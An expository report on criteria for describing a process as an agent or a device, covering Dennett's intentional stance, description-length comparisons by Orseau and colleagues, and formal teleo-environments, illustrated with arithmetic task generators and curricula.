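# When to describe a process as an agent rather than a device: formal criteria and their use on curricula and reward schedules

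## Processes, descriptions and task generators

Many processes can be described in two ways. A chess program, for example, can be described as a set of instructions that turns positions into moves, or as an opponent that plays to win. A *device description* gives a direct rule from a process's inputs and past outputs to its next output. An *agent description* presents the same process as choosing outputs that serve a stated goal in a stated environment. Philosophers, and later computer scientists, have proposed criteria for choosing between the two.

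Suppose a program sets arithmetic problems for a pupil, making the next problem harder after each right answer and easier after each wrong one. A parent watching may say that the program is trying to teach, since it keeps the pupil at the edge of what she can do. The programmer may reply that it adds one to a difficulty counter after a right answer and subtracts one after a wrong answer. Both accounts predict the next problem and neither is false, which leaves open whether the program is following a rule or trying to teach.

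### Inputs, outputs and goals

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) defines the distinction mathematically. In each round $t$, the process produces an output $y_t$ and receives an input $x_t$. For the arithmetic program, the output is the level of the next problem and the input is whether the pupil passes or fails. The *trajectory* is the record of all outputs and inputs up to a given round.

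A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each output after each possible trajectory. The *environment* is the matching rule for the other side: it gives the probability of each input, given everything so far and the latest output. Here the environment is the pupil. A *utility function* $u$ represents a goal by giving the trajectory a score between 0 and 1 at every round. The value of a policy is the score it can expect to collect,

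$$V = \mathbb{E}\left[u_1 + \gamma u_2 + \gamma^2 u_3 + \dots\right],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, below 1, makes later rounds count for less.

In this formalism, a device and a policy are the same kind of mathematical object, a function from a history to probabilities for the next output. Device and agent descriptions specify that function differently. A device description states the rule itself ("up one after a pass, down one after a failure"). An agent description states a utility function and an environment, from which the reader must work out which outputs would score best ("raise the pupil's mark in the June test, given that pupils learn in such and such a way"). Orseau and colleagues hold that every physical system admits both descriptions, so the question is how well each one explains what the system does. They also assume that the system's boundary has already been defined,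 which is easy for a program but harder for a school.

### Tasks, curricula and reward schedules

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and reward. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Narvekar, Peng and colleagues, 2020) models a task as a set of situations, a set of possible actions, the probabilities with which actions lead from one situation to another, and a reward function. A *curriculum* is the selection and order of tasks that a learner receives. The paper's everyday example is Quick Chess, which starts children on a five-by-five board with only pawns, then adds the king, and keeps adding until they are playing the full game. A designer can fix such a sequence in advance or let it develop during training in response to the learner's progress.

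A *reward schedule* is the rule that sets when a learner gets a reward and how large it is, including any change over time. The arithmetic program might give a point for every right answer in the first week and for every third right answer after that. Narvekar and colleagues count the reward function as part of the task, so a program that kept the same sums but changed the points would, strictly, have switched tasks. Distinguishing the reward schedule from the rest of the task is still useful, because a designer can change one without the other. This report uses *task generator*, which is not a standard term in that literature, for any process that supplies a learner with tasks, rewards or both, such as an exercise book or a human tutor.

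Three simple generators make useful test cases. The *sampler* draws every task from a fixed distribution, whatever the pupil does. The *staircase* sets a harder task after a pass and an easier one after a failure. The *teacher* chooses each task for its expected effect on the learner's final skill. Suppose there are five levels: adding single digits (1), adding two-digit numbers (2), adding with carrying (3), subtracting with borrowing (4) and word problems (5). Five rounds from each generator might look like this (the traces are invented):

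| Round | Sampler | Staircase | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, fail | 2, pass | 2, pass |
| 2 | 1, pass | 3, pass | 4, fail |
| 3 | 1, pass | 4, fail | 3, fail |
| 4 | 5, fail | 3, pass | 3, pass |
| 5 | 2, pass | 4, pass | 3, pass |

The levels in the teacher's column make sense if practice with carrying also helps with borrowing. After the failure at level 4, the teacher goes to level 3 and stays there through a failure and then a pass, whereas a staircase would have changed level both times.

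All three resemble methods already in use. According to the survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), when DeepMind trained its Adaptive Agent, it used uniform task sampling as a baseline for two methods that were more selective. Staircase generators are common in robotics. The one in *Learning Energy-Efficient Air--Ground Actuation for Hybrid Robots on Stair-Like Terrain* (2026) moves a simulated robot to higher steps after three consecutive successes and to lower steps after five consecutive failures.

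Teachers are harder to build. Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026), in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, write down what an ideal one would maximise. If $\pi_N$ is the learner's policy after $N$ choices of task, $P(m;\pi_N)$ its performance on task $m$, and $w(m)$ the importance of that task, the quantity is

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_m w(m)\,P(m;\pi_N)\right].$$

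Maximising it directly requires training the learner repeatedly to see where each curriculum leads, so most methods use a proxy. A popular proxy is learning progress, the recent change in performance on a task. *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* (2017) uses the absolute slope of the learning curve, which brings back tasks that the learner has begun to forget. Pappalardo and colleagues give three conditions that together guarantee that the best task to practise is the one where practice is expected to most improve performance on that same task: all tasks matter equally, practice on one has no immediate effect on the others, and practice now does not change what later practice can achieve. These conditions do not all hold for the pupil whose practice at carrying helps her with borrowing.

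*GASP* (2026) describes SOAR as a system that rewards a teacher model for a student model's measured improvement on a set of hard mathematics problems. This requires repeated rounds of training and testing the student.

A learner's success is weak evidence that its task generator is aiming at anything if a promotion rule can produce similar success. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) suggests that one can. It compares fourteen curricula for training five simulated four-legged robots on rough ground, with the same learning algorithm and number of simulation steps. The curricula included samplers, a promotion rule called a staircase, and methods that score terrain by learning progress or similar signals. On one robot, the Go1, training with the plain sampler led to success on 34.9% of random terrains at a quarter of full difficulty, compared with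 62.3% for the staircase and 61.6% for a sampler confined to easy terrain. On kinds of terrain that no method had trained on, the staircase reached 45.8% and the easy sampler 38.6%. Across all robots and test sets, the staircase was in the leading group 13 times out of 20, more often than any of the methods that score terrain. The study used only one learning algorithm, and its significance tests were not corrected for the number of comparisons.

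### Weighing one description against another

The outputs may not help much either, at least at first. Suppose an onlooker sees levels 2, 3, 4 and 3, with a pass, a pass and a failure in between. The staircase's column begins this way, but the sampler can produce the same four levels by luck. A teacher can also produce them if, in its model of the pupil, each level prepares for the next. It goes up while the pupil passes, and it takes the failure at borrowing as a sign that carrying needs more work.

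Probability theory says how far the four outputs should move the onlooker. The probability of $A$ given $B$ is the probability of both divided by the probability of $B$. Applying that definition twice yields Bayes' rule for a hypothesis $H$ and data $D$:

$$P(H \mid D) = \frac{P(H)\,P(D \mid H)}{P(D)}.$$

$P(H)$ is the *prior*, the probability of the hypothesis before the data. $P(D \mid H)$ is the *likelihood*, the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. $P(H \mid D)$ is the *posterior*, the probability of the hypothesis after the data. We treat the pupil's passes and failures as given, because the hypotheses concern only the generator.

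Suppose each of the three generators has a prior of one third, the staircase always begins at level 2, and the teacher has the model of the pupil just described. The sampler picks each of five levels with equal probability, so its likelihood over the four rounds is $(1/5)^4$, or 1 in 625. The staircase and the teacher each have a likelihood of 1. The sampler's posterior therefore drops to 1 in 1,251, which nearly rules it out. The staircase and the teacher share the rest equally, because the four rounds provide no evidence for one over the other.

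One alternative to giving each hypothesis a prior of one third is to base priors on *description length*, the number of bits needed to state a hypothesis and, given it, the observed behaviour. Four tosses of a fair coin come out in any particular order with probability $2^{-4}$, and writing that order down takes four bits. More generally, the most efficient code uses $-\log_2 p$ bits for an event of probability $p$. Orseau and colleagues go from length to probability instead. They give a device that takes $\ell$ bits to state in some programming language a prior weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so every extra bit halves the weight. Multiplying a prior by a likelihood then amounts to adding two lengths.

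Suppose the sampler takes 5 bits to state and the staircase takes 12 (invented figures). Each of the sampler's draws adds $\log_2 5$, or about 2.3 bits, while the staircase's outputs add nothing because its rule already fixes them. After one round the sampler's total is shorter, at 7.3 bits against 12. After four rounds it is 14.3 bits against 12, which favors the staircase by 2.3 bits, or odds of about five to one. As long as the staircase and the teacher predict the same tasks, only the lengths of their statements can decide between them.

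Two descriptions of a process can be compared on cases where they predict different choices. *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (Harootonian, Ho and colleagues, 2026) does this with a teaching task. A learner travels through a network of points that carry rewards, knowing only some of the connections. The teacher sees the learner's route and reveals one connection. A *Bayes-optimal* teacher works out which connections the learner probably lacks and reveals the one that would help most. A cruder rule adds up the rewards at the two ends of each connection and picks the largest sum. On some networks both methods pick the same connection, so a good choice is not evidence that the teacher reasoned about the learner. On others the cruder rule does much worse. Over 40 trials per simulated teacher, the Bayes-optimal account best fitted the choices of most of the language models,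 whereas human teachers fell into a better group and a worse one.

Observing a process is sometimes not enough, and one has to intervene on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives the example of a barometer, whose reading correlates with the arrival of storms because air pressure drives both. Moving the dial by hand does not change the weather. The encyclopedia's *Causal Models* (2018) defines *intervening* on a variable as setting its value by a process that overrides its usual causes and leaves the other causal relations unchanged.

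When a staircase sets the level in the arithmetic program, an onlooker who sees it drop from 4 to 3 can infer that the pupil failed, much as one infers the weather from a barometer. Forcing the level down by hand gives no evidence about her last answer, though it changes what she practises next. If the onlooker instead enters "fail" for a pupil who passed, the staircase goes down a level, whereas the sampler draws the next level with the same probabilities as before.

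### Three questions

The question "Is it trying to teach?" combines three questions: whether it helps to describe the process as having a goal, if so which goal, and whether the process has a mind.

Methods for inferring goals from behaviour assume that the system is an agent. As Orseau and colleagues point out, inferring a goal does not settle whether that assumption is true. A procedure with a list of candidate goals will return whichever fits best, even for the sampler's 4, 1, 1, 5, 2. That goal has to be compared with a device description before we accept it.

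Answering "yes" to the first question can leave the second open. The staircase's outputs suit the goal of raising the pupil's skill, but also the goals of keeping her passing about half the time or finding out how far she has got. In the 1940s, statisticians used the same up-and-down rule purely to estimate how sensitive explosives were, lowering the stimulus after a detonation and raising it after a dud. Even "raise the pupil's skill" is imprecise. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) trains tutoring models on a simulated student's learning gain, and finds that this reward favours teaching over giving the answer only when learning is measured in certain ways.

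Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, treats elementary forms of agency separately from conscious agency, and argues that taking human intentional action as the model makes the elementary forms hard to account for. The criteria for choosing between device and agent descriptions deal with elementary agency and sometimes with conscious agency. They assess what attributing a goal to a process adds to prediction, compression or causal explanation, in the spirit of the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, which predicts a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. A process's score on these criteria is not evidence for or against its having experience. For example, a tutor who reads out problems from an exercise book in order has a mind, but the best way to predict the next problem is to look at the next one in the book.

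## The intentional stance: goals as a means of prediction

A parent who has never seen the arithmetic program's code can still predict what it will do. She supposes that it wants her daughter to improve, sees that the girl has just failed at borrowing, and expects an easier problem next. Daniel Dennett thought that the success of such predictions makes talk of beliefs and goals true. On his view, a thing has a goal if treating it as having that goal is a good way to predict what it does. He developed the idea in the 1970s and returned to it in *Intentional Systems Theory* (2007).

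### Three ways to predict

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, compares three strategies. Someone who takes the *physical stance* finds out what a thing is made of and what is acting on it, then applies the laws of physics. A chemist does this in the laboratory, and so does a cook who knows what happens to a pot left too long on the burner.

An observer taking the *design stance* ignores the physics and assumes that a thing has a certain design and will work as designed. Almost anyone can tell from the face of an alarm clock when it will ring, without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. These predictions fail when the thing no longer works as designed. Predicting what an alarm clock will do when it is full of liquid helium, for example, requires physics.

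An observer takes the *intentional stance* in four steps. She first decides to treat the thing as a rational agent. She works out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then what it ought to want. She then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

Under Dennett's rules, the observer assumes that the agent believes every truth that is relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. To attribute a false belief, the observer needs a special history that explains it, usually one that starts from true beliefs, as when a reliable friend passes on a mistake. The observer starts with the desires that are standard for that kind of agent, which for people include survival, food and comfort. The observer also assumes perfect rationality at first, then lowers that assumption as the behaviour requires.

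Dennett's examples range from clams to stockbrokers but do not include task generators, so applying the stance to them here extends his view. Suppose the pupil has just failed at borrowing, and an observer wants to predict what the teacher, the generator that chooses tasks for their effect on final skill, will set next. The teacher ought to believe that she cannot borrow yet and, if it has a decent model of arithmetic, that practice at carrying would help. It wants her to end up skilled, so the observer predicts that it will set carrying. If she then fails at carrying too, the observer is less sure, because both more carrying and a return to easier addition would make sense. Dennett does not require certainty. In chess, most legal moves have nothing to recommend them, and the stance is useful because it narrows the options to perhaps half a dozen.

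### What the lectern lacks

The intentional stance works, at least a little, on a wide range of things. An electrician once told Dennett that lightning always wants the best way to ground but can be tricked into taking second best, and the advice helped to protect a water pump. The worry is that the stance might work on everything. Dennett's test case was the lectern in the room where he was speaking. If we treat the lectern as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, we correctly predict that it will stay put.

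Dennett does not treat a lectern as an agent because, when we attribute a belief and a desire to it, we get "no predictive power from it that we did not antecedently have". Everyone already knew that the lectern would do nothing, and he chose the belief and the desire to match. Similarly, anyone who claims that an exercise book wants the pupil to do sum 7 next has learned this by looking at sum 7.

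A thermostat is harder to classify. People who don't understand machinery may find it useful to think that the thermostat wants the room warmer, but an engineer doesn't need to. It would be odd if whether the thermostat had a goal depended on who was observing it. Dennett says that observers can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but that how well it would work is an objective matter.

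He defends this by imagining Martians who are such good physicists that they can predict Wall Street particle by particle. They foresee the exact movements of a stockbroker's fingers as he dials to order 500 shares. But many other movements, by many other people, would have placed the same order and affected the market in the same way. Martians who do not see this have missed a real pattern. Similarly, a Martian might foresee that the teacher's next sum is 27 + 15 without noticing that 38 + 44 would have served equally well, because both involve carrying.

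The lectern test now looks awkward, because whether a prediction adds to what an observer already had depends on the observer, and the Martians could already predict everything. The test makes better sense as a comparison between descriptions, based on whether stating a goal lets anyone predict more from less, which requires a way to measure "less".

### Patterns and compression

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, takes his measure from information theory. He prints six frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. One program made all six by alternating ten black dots with ten white dots in each row, which produces five black bars, and then adding different amounts of random noise. The bars are almost perfect in one frame and unrecognizable in another. Sending a frame dot by dot, as a *bit map*, takes 900 bits. When few dots are wrong, sending the rule for the bars and a list of exceptions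 takes fewer bits.

The saving shrinks as the noise grows. Naming one dot out of 900 takes about ten bits, so listing nine wrong dots takes 90 bits, and listing ninety would use up the whole saving. An efficient code needs fewer bits than a list. If each dot has a one-in-four chance of being wrong, the code needs about 730 bits on average, plus a few for the rule. If the chance is one in two, even an efficient code saves nothing.

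Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, whether or not anyone can find that description. Two people can therefore find different real patterns in the same data. Dennett imagines Jones, who bets on the next dot using a simple rule and accepts many errors, and Brown, who uses a complicated rule and makes few. Both get rich. Brown may call his pattern more real, but Jones can reply that he does much less work to earn his money.

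The intentional stance can enormously reduce the computation needed to predict a system. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells switches on and off by a single rule about how many of each cell's neighbours are on. An observer who applies the rule can predict every cell perfectly. In principle, one could build a chess-playing computer from something like ten trillion of these cells. An observer who recognises the chess player can ignore the cells and predict White's next move by working out the best one. This prediction will sometimes be wrong, because the program may play badly or debris may drift in and break the machine. According to Dennett, physical predictions trump design predictions, which trump intentional ones, but the extra reliability usually requires an impractical amount of computation.

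Most task generators are much smaller than that. Writing out a hundred tasks drawn from five levels takes about 232 bits. Given the pupil's results, the rule "up after a pass, down after a failure" reproduces all hundred tasks of a staircase. So does "it wants to keep her at the edge of what she can do", once someone has spelled out what that requires. Both descriptions are much shorter than the bit map, the full list of tasks, so both patterns are real by Dennett's criterion. That criterion is easy to meet, and it does not determine which description to prefer.

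The sampler's hundred tasks probably can't be compressed at all. But The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren*, a review of a later Dennett collection, distinguishes between reproducing one signal and reproducing the statistics of a family of signals. The second is easy even for random data, because one can model coin tossing by tossing a coin. The sampler therefore has a very short description as a source of tasks, and that description includes no goal.

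### The criterion as an argument

Dennett's case for saying that a process has beliefs and goals comes down to four premises:

1. An observer can work out which beliefs and desires the process ought to have.
2. Predictions from them come true reliably and cover a good deal of its behaviour.
3. The predictions give the observer more than she put in.
4. Nothing else is necessary for having beliefs and desires.

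Almost anything satisfies the first premise, as the lectern shows. The difficulty with a task generator is choosing which desire to attribute to it. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay on Dennett by jbkjr (2021), raises this problem for AI systems, since an observer cannot assume that they want food, comfort or survival. The observer has to rely on the task generator's setting. A sequence of puzzles in a school program suggests that the generator wants to teach, while the same sequence in a mobile game suggests that it wants to keep someone at the screen.

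The requirement of reliable prediction rules out the sampler, because the observer's guess about the next level will be right only one time in five, whatever goal she gives it. The staircase meets this requirement every time, but Dennett also requires that prediction be voluminous. The staircase hardly has enough behaviour for that, since it makes one kind of choice and has only two options at most levels.

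The requirement that a goal add predictive power distinguishes the teacher from the staircase. A parent who knows nothing about the staircase's code can predict it better by supposing that it wants her daughter to improve. But the promotion rule would help her just as much, and it is equally short and never wrong. A direct rule for the teacher would have to list what to set after each of a great many histories, and the goal replaces that list.

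The fourth premise is the contentious one. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs must be structures in the brain, sentences in a "language of thought", and that a pattern in behaviour is only their effect. Dennett replies by distinguishing two claims. The first is that the intentional stance picks out a real pattern in behaviour, which he regards as beyond doubt. The second is that a matching pattern inside the head produces it. He thinks some version of the second claim may well be true, but that the first does not depend on it.

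### Objections and replies

Dennett accepts that thermostats have beliefs, which many readers will find too permissive, but he argues that those beliefs have almost no content. Connected to other equipment, the same device could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing about it makes its states concern heat in particular. Suppose it could also detect shivering occupants, use some knowledge of geography and buy its own fuel. Each addition would leave fewer other jobs it could do and make its beliefs more definitely about the temperature of this room. Real belief does not begin at any particular point along the way. The staircase is at the thermostat's end of this scale, since the same up-and-down rule was once used to test explosives.

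Millhouse (2021) proposes a stricter test than Dennett's. A physical system instantiates a pattern well if a short program can compute the interpretation of the system as having that pattern. This would exclude a codebook, drawn up afterwards, that translates the sampler's 4, 1, 1, 5, 2 into the decisions of a master teacher, because the codebook itself would supply those decisions. The test would not obviously exclude the lectern, because its single belief and single desire are very easy to attribute to it.

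A lookup table is a problem for the claim that a process needs only predictable behaviour to count as an agent. Suppose someone works out what the teacher would set after every possible run of passes and failures and stores the answers in a table. A program that reads from the table behaves exactly as the teacher does, so the intentional stance predicts it equally well, even though the program only looks up answers.

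Dennett's remarks on combinatorial explosion suggest a reply. Small increases in what a system has to handle multiply the machinery it needs, so any finite system that copes with a rich world must be doing something cleverer than storing answers. A table for sixty rounds of passes and failures would need more than a billion billion entries, but a table for five rounds needs only 31 and would fit on a sheet of paper. The reply therefore works for people but not for short curricula. For a short curriculum, a defender of Dennett has to accept either that the sheet of paper, with someone to read it out, has the teacher's goal, or that the goal belongs to whoever filled it in.

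Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a different problem in a comment on *Grokking the Intentional Stance*. He mostly agreed with the essay's account of what people mean by "agent", but arguments about the dangers of AI concern what a system will do in new circumstances. If "agent" means only that the intentional stance has predicted a system well so far, calling the system an agent gives no reason to expect the stance to keep working in those circumstances. Shah thought the reason would have to come from elsewhere, such as how the system works inside or what its training method tends to produce.

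jbkjr replied that one can require the intentional description to hold in new situations as well as old ones. Whether it will do so depends on further assumptions about the system's construction, but those assumptions explain why the stance works and do not replace it as the account of agency. Shah agreed. The exchange leaves the definition standing and takes away any right to extrapolate from it alone. If a pupil has so far always tried her best, her record cannot tell a parent what the program will do once she starts failing on purpose to get easier sums.

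Dennett's explanation for why the stance works is that evolution made people roughly rational and engineers made thermostats easy to understand as pursuing a temperature. An observer can therefore extrapolate with some confidence to conditions like those the system evolved in or was designed for. Outside those conditions, predictions may fail, as in Dennett's example of an alarm clock in liquid helium, whose behavior can't be predicted from its design.

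The intentional stance also assumes rationality, and real systems fall short of it. A tutor can be trying to teach and still choose badly. Dennett advises starting from perfect rationality and revising downward, allowing for mistakes as Jones does. He sets aside the "particularly knotty problems of interpretation" that irrationality raises. But any failed prediction can then be explained in two ways: the observer has the wrong goal in mind, or the system reasoned badly. If the teacher sets a word problem for a pupil who cannot yet carry, perhaps it wants to find out how she copes with frustration, or perhaps it is trying to teach her and chose the wrong problem. Examining how the teacher makes its choices might settle the question, but that means switching to the design stance. Dennett replies that sometimes there is no fact about which beliefs and desires such a system has. This is consistent,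 but it does not help an observer predict the next task.

### Beliefs and goals in mathematical form

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) express part of Dennett's account mathematically in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, with the proofs in a companion paper. They imagine an observer who knows a system's entire policy, including what it would do after inputs that never arrive. The observer asks which combinations of goal and belief would make that policy the best possible one.

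A *teleo-environment* packages the goal and the beliefs together. It is an imagined world that takes in the system's outputs and returns its inputs. At each step it also gives off a signal for success or no success, which the system does not see. A policy $\pi$ is optimal for a teleo-environment $\varepsilon$ if no other policy $\pi'$ has a better chance of at least one success:

$$P(\text{success at some step} \mid \pi, \varepsilon) \;\ge\; P(\text{success at some step} \mid \pi', \varepsilon) \quad \text{for every } \pi'.$$

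When this holds, the observer may treat the system as believing that it lives in $\varepsilon$ and wanting to succeed there. $\varepsilon$ need not resemble the real world.

Earlier papers from the same line of research started from a system's internal states. As McGregor and colleagues recount, Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) interpreted each state as a belief about something hidden. For the interpretation to be consistent, each input must move the system to a state that represents the belief Bayes' rule would give. Biehl and Virgo (2022) extended this to rational behaviour by also requiring the output in each state to be optimal given the belief.

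A made-up tutoring program illustrates the two conditions. Every worksheet ends with a carrying question, and the program's only memory is a counter that starts at 0, goes up by one for a right answer and down by one for a wrong one. When the counter is at 3 or more, the program hands out a sheet on borrowing; otherwise it hands out one on carrying. The hidden fact is whether the pupil has mastered carrying. Suppose pupils who have mastered it answer correctly 80% of the time, the others 20%, and no sheet changes a pupil's mastery during the session. Then each right answer multiplies the odds of mastery by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each wrong answer divides them by 4.

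| Counter | Odds of mastery, starting from 1:1 | Odds of mastery, starting from 1:32 | Sheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1:1 | 1:32 | carrying |
| 1 | 4:1 | 1:8 | carrying |
| 2 | 16:1 | 1:2 | carrying |
| 3 | 64:1 | 2:1 | borrowing |

Both columns of odds are consistent readings, because the counter always moves to the number that stands for the updated odds. Each column needs a different goal to make the outputs optimal as well. A program that starts from even odds should wait for a count of 3 if moving a pupil on too early is, say, 32 times as bad as holding one back. A program that starts from 1:32 should wait for the same count if the two mistakes are equally bad. The same code could therefore be very cautious or very pessimistic about its pupils, and we cannot tell which from its behaviour. McGregor and colleagues point out more generally that we can infer a chooser's preferences from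 its choices only if we know its beliefs, and vice versa.

Their main theorem describes how an attribution changes over time. If a policy is optimal for a teleo-environment now, then after the next output and input, the rest of the policy is optimal for an updated version of that teleo-environment. The update follows Bayes' rule, but it conditions on the system not having succeeded yet as well as on what the system has seen, even though the system cannot see whether it has succeeded and may already have done so. They call this *value-laden filtering*.

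Their abstract example can be applied to a classroom. A tutor wants the pupil to grasp carrying at least once. Its first explanation works with probability 0.9, but it cannot tell whether it did. Next it can set a harder problem, which gives a second success if the explanation worked, or explain again, which gives a first success if it did not. Explaining again raises the chance of at least one success to 1, while the harder problem leaves it at 0.9. But a tutor that forgot about past successes and updated only on what it had seen would assign probability 0.9 to the first explanation having worked, and would set the harder problem. Conditioning on "no success yet" rules out the first explanation having worked, so the tutor correctly chooses to explain again.

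It also attributes a strange belief to the tutor, which is now certain that the pupil has not understood, even though nine pupils in ten have. The paper gives another attribution that fits the same behaviour, in which the tutor updates in the ordinary way and keeps its 0.9 but places no value on any success after the first. An observer can choose either attribution, so a good intentional description can include a belief that is not a sensible forecast.

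The formal version sharpens the complaint that the stance admits too much. McGregor and colleagues prove that every deterministic policy is the uniquely optimal policy for some teleo-environment. There is always one in which any departure from the system's actual behaviour makes success permanently impossible. This result covers the exercise book, the staircase and any teacher that never randomises. The sampler cannot be uniquely optimal for anything, because a random mixture of policies is never better than the best policy in the mixture. Unique optimality therefore separates deterministic processes from random ones, a distinction that has little to do with whether a process is trying to teach. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet use their framework to determine which attributions are more natural or useful. They also see the theorem as a challenge for attempts to detect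 agents from behaviour, such as the Bayesian comparison by Orseau and colleagues.

They suspect that the answer lies in bounded cognition, where one asks whether a policy is the best available to a system with limited memory or some other handicap. Suppose the tutoring program's counter cannot go above 3. After four right answers the odds in the first column should be 256:1, but the counter still reads 3. One wrong answer then lowers it to 2 and sends the pupil back to carrying. An agent that remembered everything would still have odds of 64:1 and would stay with borrowing. Neither column is a consistent reading any more, but the program might still do as well as anything with so small a memory could.

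McGregor and colleagues show that, for some kinds of limitation, the observer can still attribute beliefs that update by value-laden filtering. This fails for other kinds, as they show with a version of the absent-minded driver. In the puzzle's simple form, a driver has to turn off at the second of two identical junctions but cannot remember whether he has already passed one. If he always turns off he leaves too early, and if he never does he misses the exit. His best plan is to turn off with probability one half at each junction, which succeeds a quarter of the time. The best policy in their version is also random, and no attribution that updates by value-laden filtering fits it. When memory is limited, therefore, an observer cannot always describe a good policy as the work of a mind that keeps its beliefs up to date, nor can she take randomness as a sign that a process has no aim.

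### The design stance as a third option

The choice between a device description and an agent description leaves out Dennett's design stance, in which an observer can predict a thing's behaviour from what it is for, without knowing its exact rule or crediting it with beliefs. Most people predict alarm clocks this way. It is often the natural way to predict task generators too, since most of them were built for a purpose.

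The pupil who fails on purpose could also be using a staircase program that records how long she takes to answer. She types nonsense within a second for each problem. Under the intentional stance, we assume an agent knows every relevant truth that its experience has made available, so a program that wants her to improve ought to know that she is not trying and keep the level where it is. Under the design stance, we expect the program to lower the level because its designer built it to do so after a failure, and it does. A defender of the goal can add that the program does not understand response times, and then make a similar excuse for the next failed prediction. With each excuse, the agent description comes closer to restating the promotion rule at greater length.

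The design stance is less useful for the teacher, because knowing that its makers built it to raise pupils' final skill is not enough to predict which problem comes next. To predict that, the observer has to work out what would help this pupil, given her record, which is the calculation the intentional stance calls for. The two stances now give the same predictions, but they can still differ on where the purpose comes from.

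*The Design Stance and Its Artefacts* (2013) splits Dennett's design stance into an *intentional designer stance* and a *teleological design stance*. As the names suggest, the first concerns a designer's intentions and the second concerns the purposes of the thing itself. With this split, the design stance no longer fits neatly between the physical stance and the intentional one. For example, a parent who has not turned the page of the exercise book can often guess sum 7 by asking what a sensible author would want a child to do after sum 6. Her prediction may well be good, but she makes it by attributing beliefs and desires to the book's author rather than to the book.

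## Comparing the shortest agent account with the shortest device account

By Dennett's measure, the staircase's rule and its goal both describe real patterns, so the measure does not settle which description to prefer. Orseau and colleagues count the bits an observer needs to reproduce a system's outputs using a rule, count the bits she needs using a goal, and convert the difference into a probability that the system is an agent.

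Examples from Dennett illustrate the comparison. Newton's laws directly predict the path of a falling stone, so the device description is better. Saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola rather than some other path. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the device description, "start heating if the room is colder than the setting", and the agent description, "keep the room close to the setting", are about equally simple.

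The third case is the policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. The network takes in a position and produces a move without searching ahead, so it is entirely reactive. A device description of it would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas the agent description, "it wants to win at Go", takes one line. Orseau and colleagues therefore hold that a system can react mechanically to its inputs and still be a good candidate for an agent description.

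The Go case is less clear. "It wants to win" predicts a move only if the observer can work out which moves win, and the length of the sentence doesn't include that work. Several moves may also serve the goal equally well. If 50 of the 250 legal moves in a position would keep a won game won, an observer who knows the goal still needs $\log_2 50$, or 5.6 bits, to specify the move, compared with 8.0 bits if she doesn't know the goal. To compare the descriptions properly, we have to count these remaining bits as well as the length of the goal.

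### The device side

Many rules could have produced the same outputs, so Orseau and colleagues consider every rule in some chosen set. Each device $d$ has a prior weight $w_d$, and the weights add up to 1. If $d(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the rule gives to the whole sequence of outputs $y$, given the inputs $x$, then the probability of those outputs under the device hypothesis is a weighted average, or *mixture*:

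$$M_d(y \mid x) = \sum_d w_d\, d(y \mid x).$$

This sum is closely related to the shortest device account. Let $d^*$ be the rule that gives the shortest total description. Its term is part of the sum, so the sum is at least as large as that term, and taking logarithms gives

$$-\log_2 M_d(y \mid x) \;\le\; -\log_2 w_{d^*} - \log_2 d^*(y \mid x).$$

The right-hand side is the description length of $d^*$, so the mixture is never longer than the best single account. It is usually not much shorter, because a rule whose account is ten bits longer than that of $d^*$ contributes only about a thousandth as much to the sum as $d^*$ does.

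The bits needed to state the rule are also counted only once. Twelve bits is a lot after four rounds but hardly matters after a thousand, so the observer's prior preferences among rules have less influence as the record grows.

### The agent side

The agent account uses utility functions instead of rules. Given a utility function $u$, the observer expects the system to choose one of the outputs with the highest value. Real systems make mistakes, so each utility function comes with an error rate $\epsilon$. The system chooses uniformly at random among the best outputs with probability $1-\epsilon$, and uniformly at random among the others with probability $\epsilon$.

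The observer doesn't know the error rate, so she averages over every rate from 0 to 1, giving them equal weight. Suppose that in $T$ rounds the system chose a best output $T^+$ times and some other output $T^-$ times. The average is a standard integral:

$$\int_0^1 (1-\epsilon)^{T^+}\epsilon^{T^-}\,d\epsilon = \frac{1}{T+1}\binom{T}{T^+}^{-1}.$$

If $|Y|$ is the number of possible outputs and $|Y_k^*|$ is the number that tie for best in round $k$, the probability of the whole sequence under goal $u$ is

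$$\pi_u(y \mid x) = \left(\prod_{\text{best}} \frac{1}{|Y_k^*|}\right)\left(\prod_{\text{other}} \frac{1}{|Y|-|Y_k^*|}\right)\frac{1}{T+1}\binom{T}{T^+}^{-1}.$$

The first product covers the rounds with a best output, and the second covers the rest.

Each factor has a plain meaning as a cost. Suppose a system makes ten moves on a grid, each up, down, left or right, and could be heading for any of four places. It makes one mistake, in a round where only one move was best. In four other rounds two moves were equally good, and it took one of them. This invented example costs the following:

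| What the agent account has to state | Factor | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Which of the four places is the goal | 1/4 | 2.0 |
| How many of the ten moves were mistakes | 1/11 | 3.5 |
| Which move was the mistake | 1/10 | 3.3 |
| Which of the three worse moves it was | 1/3 | 1.6 |
| Which of two equally good moves, four times | (1/2)⁴ | 4.0 |

The agent account takes 14.4 bits in total, whereas writing out ten moves at two bits each takes 20. Without the mistake, the agent account would take 9.5 bits, so a single mistake removes almost half of the saving from describing the moves by their goal.

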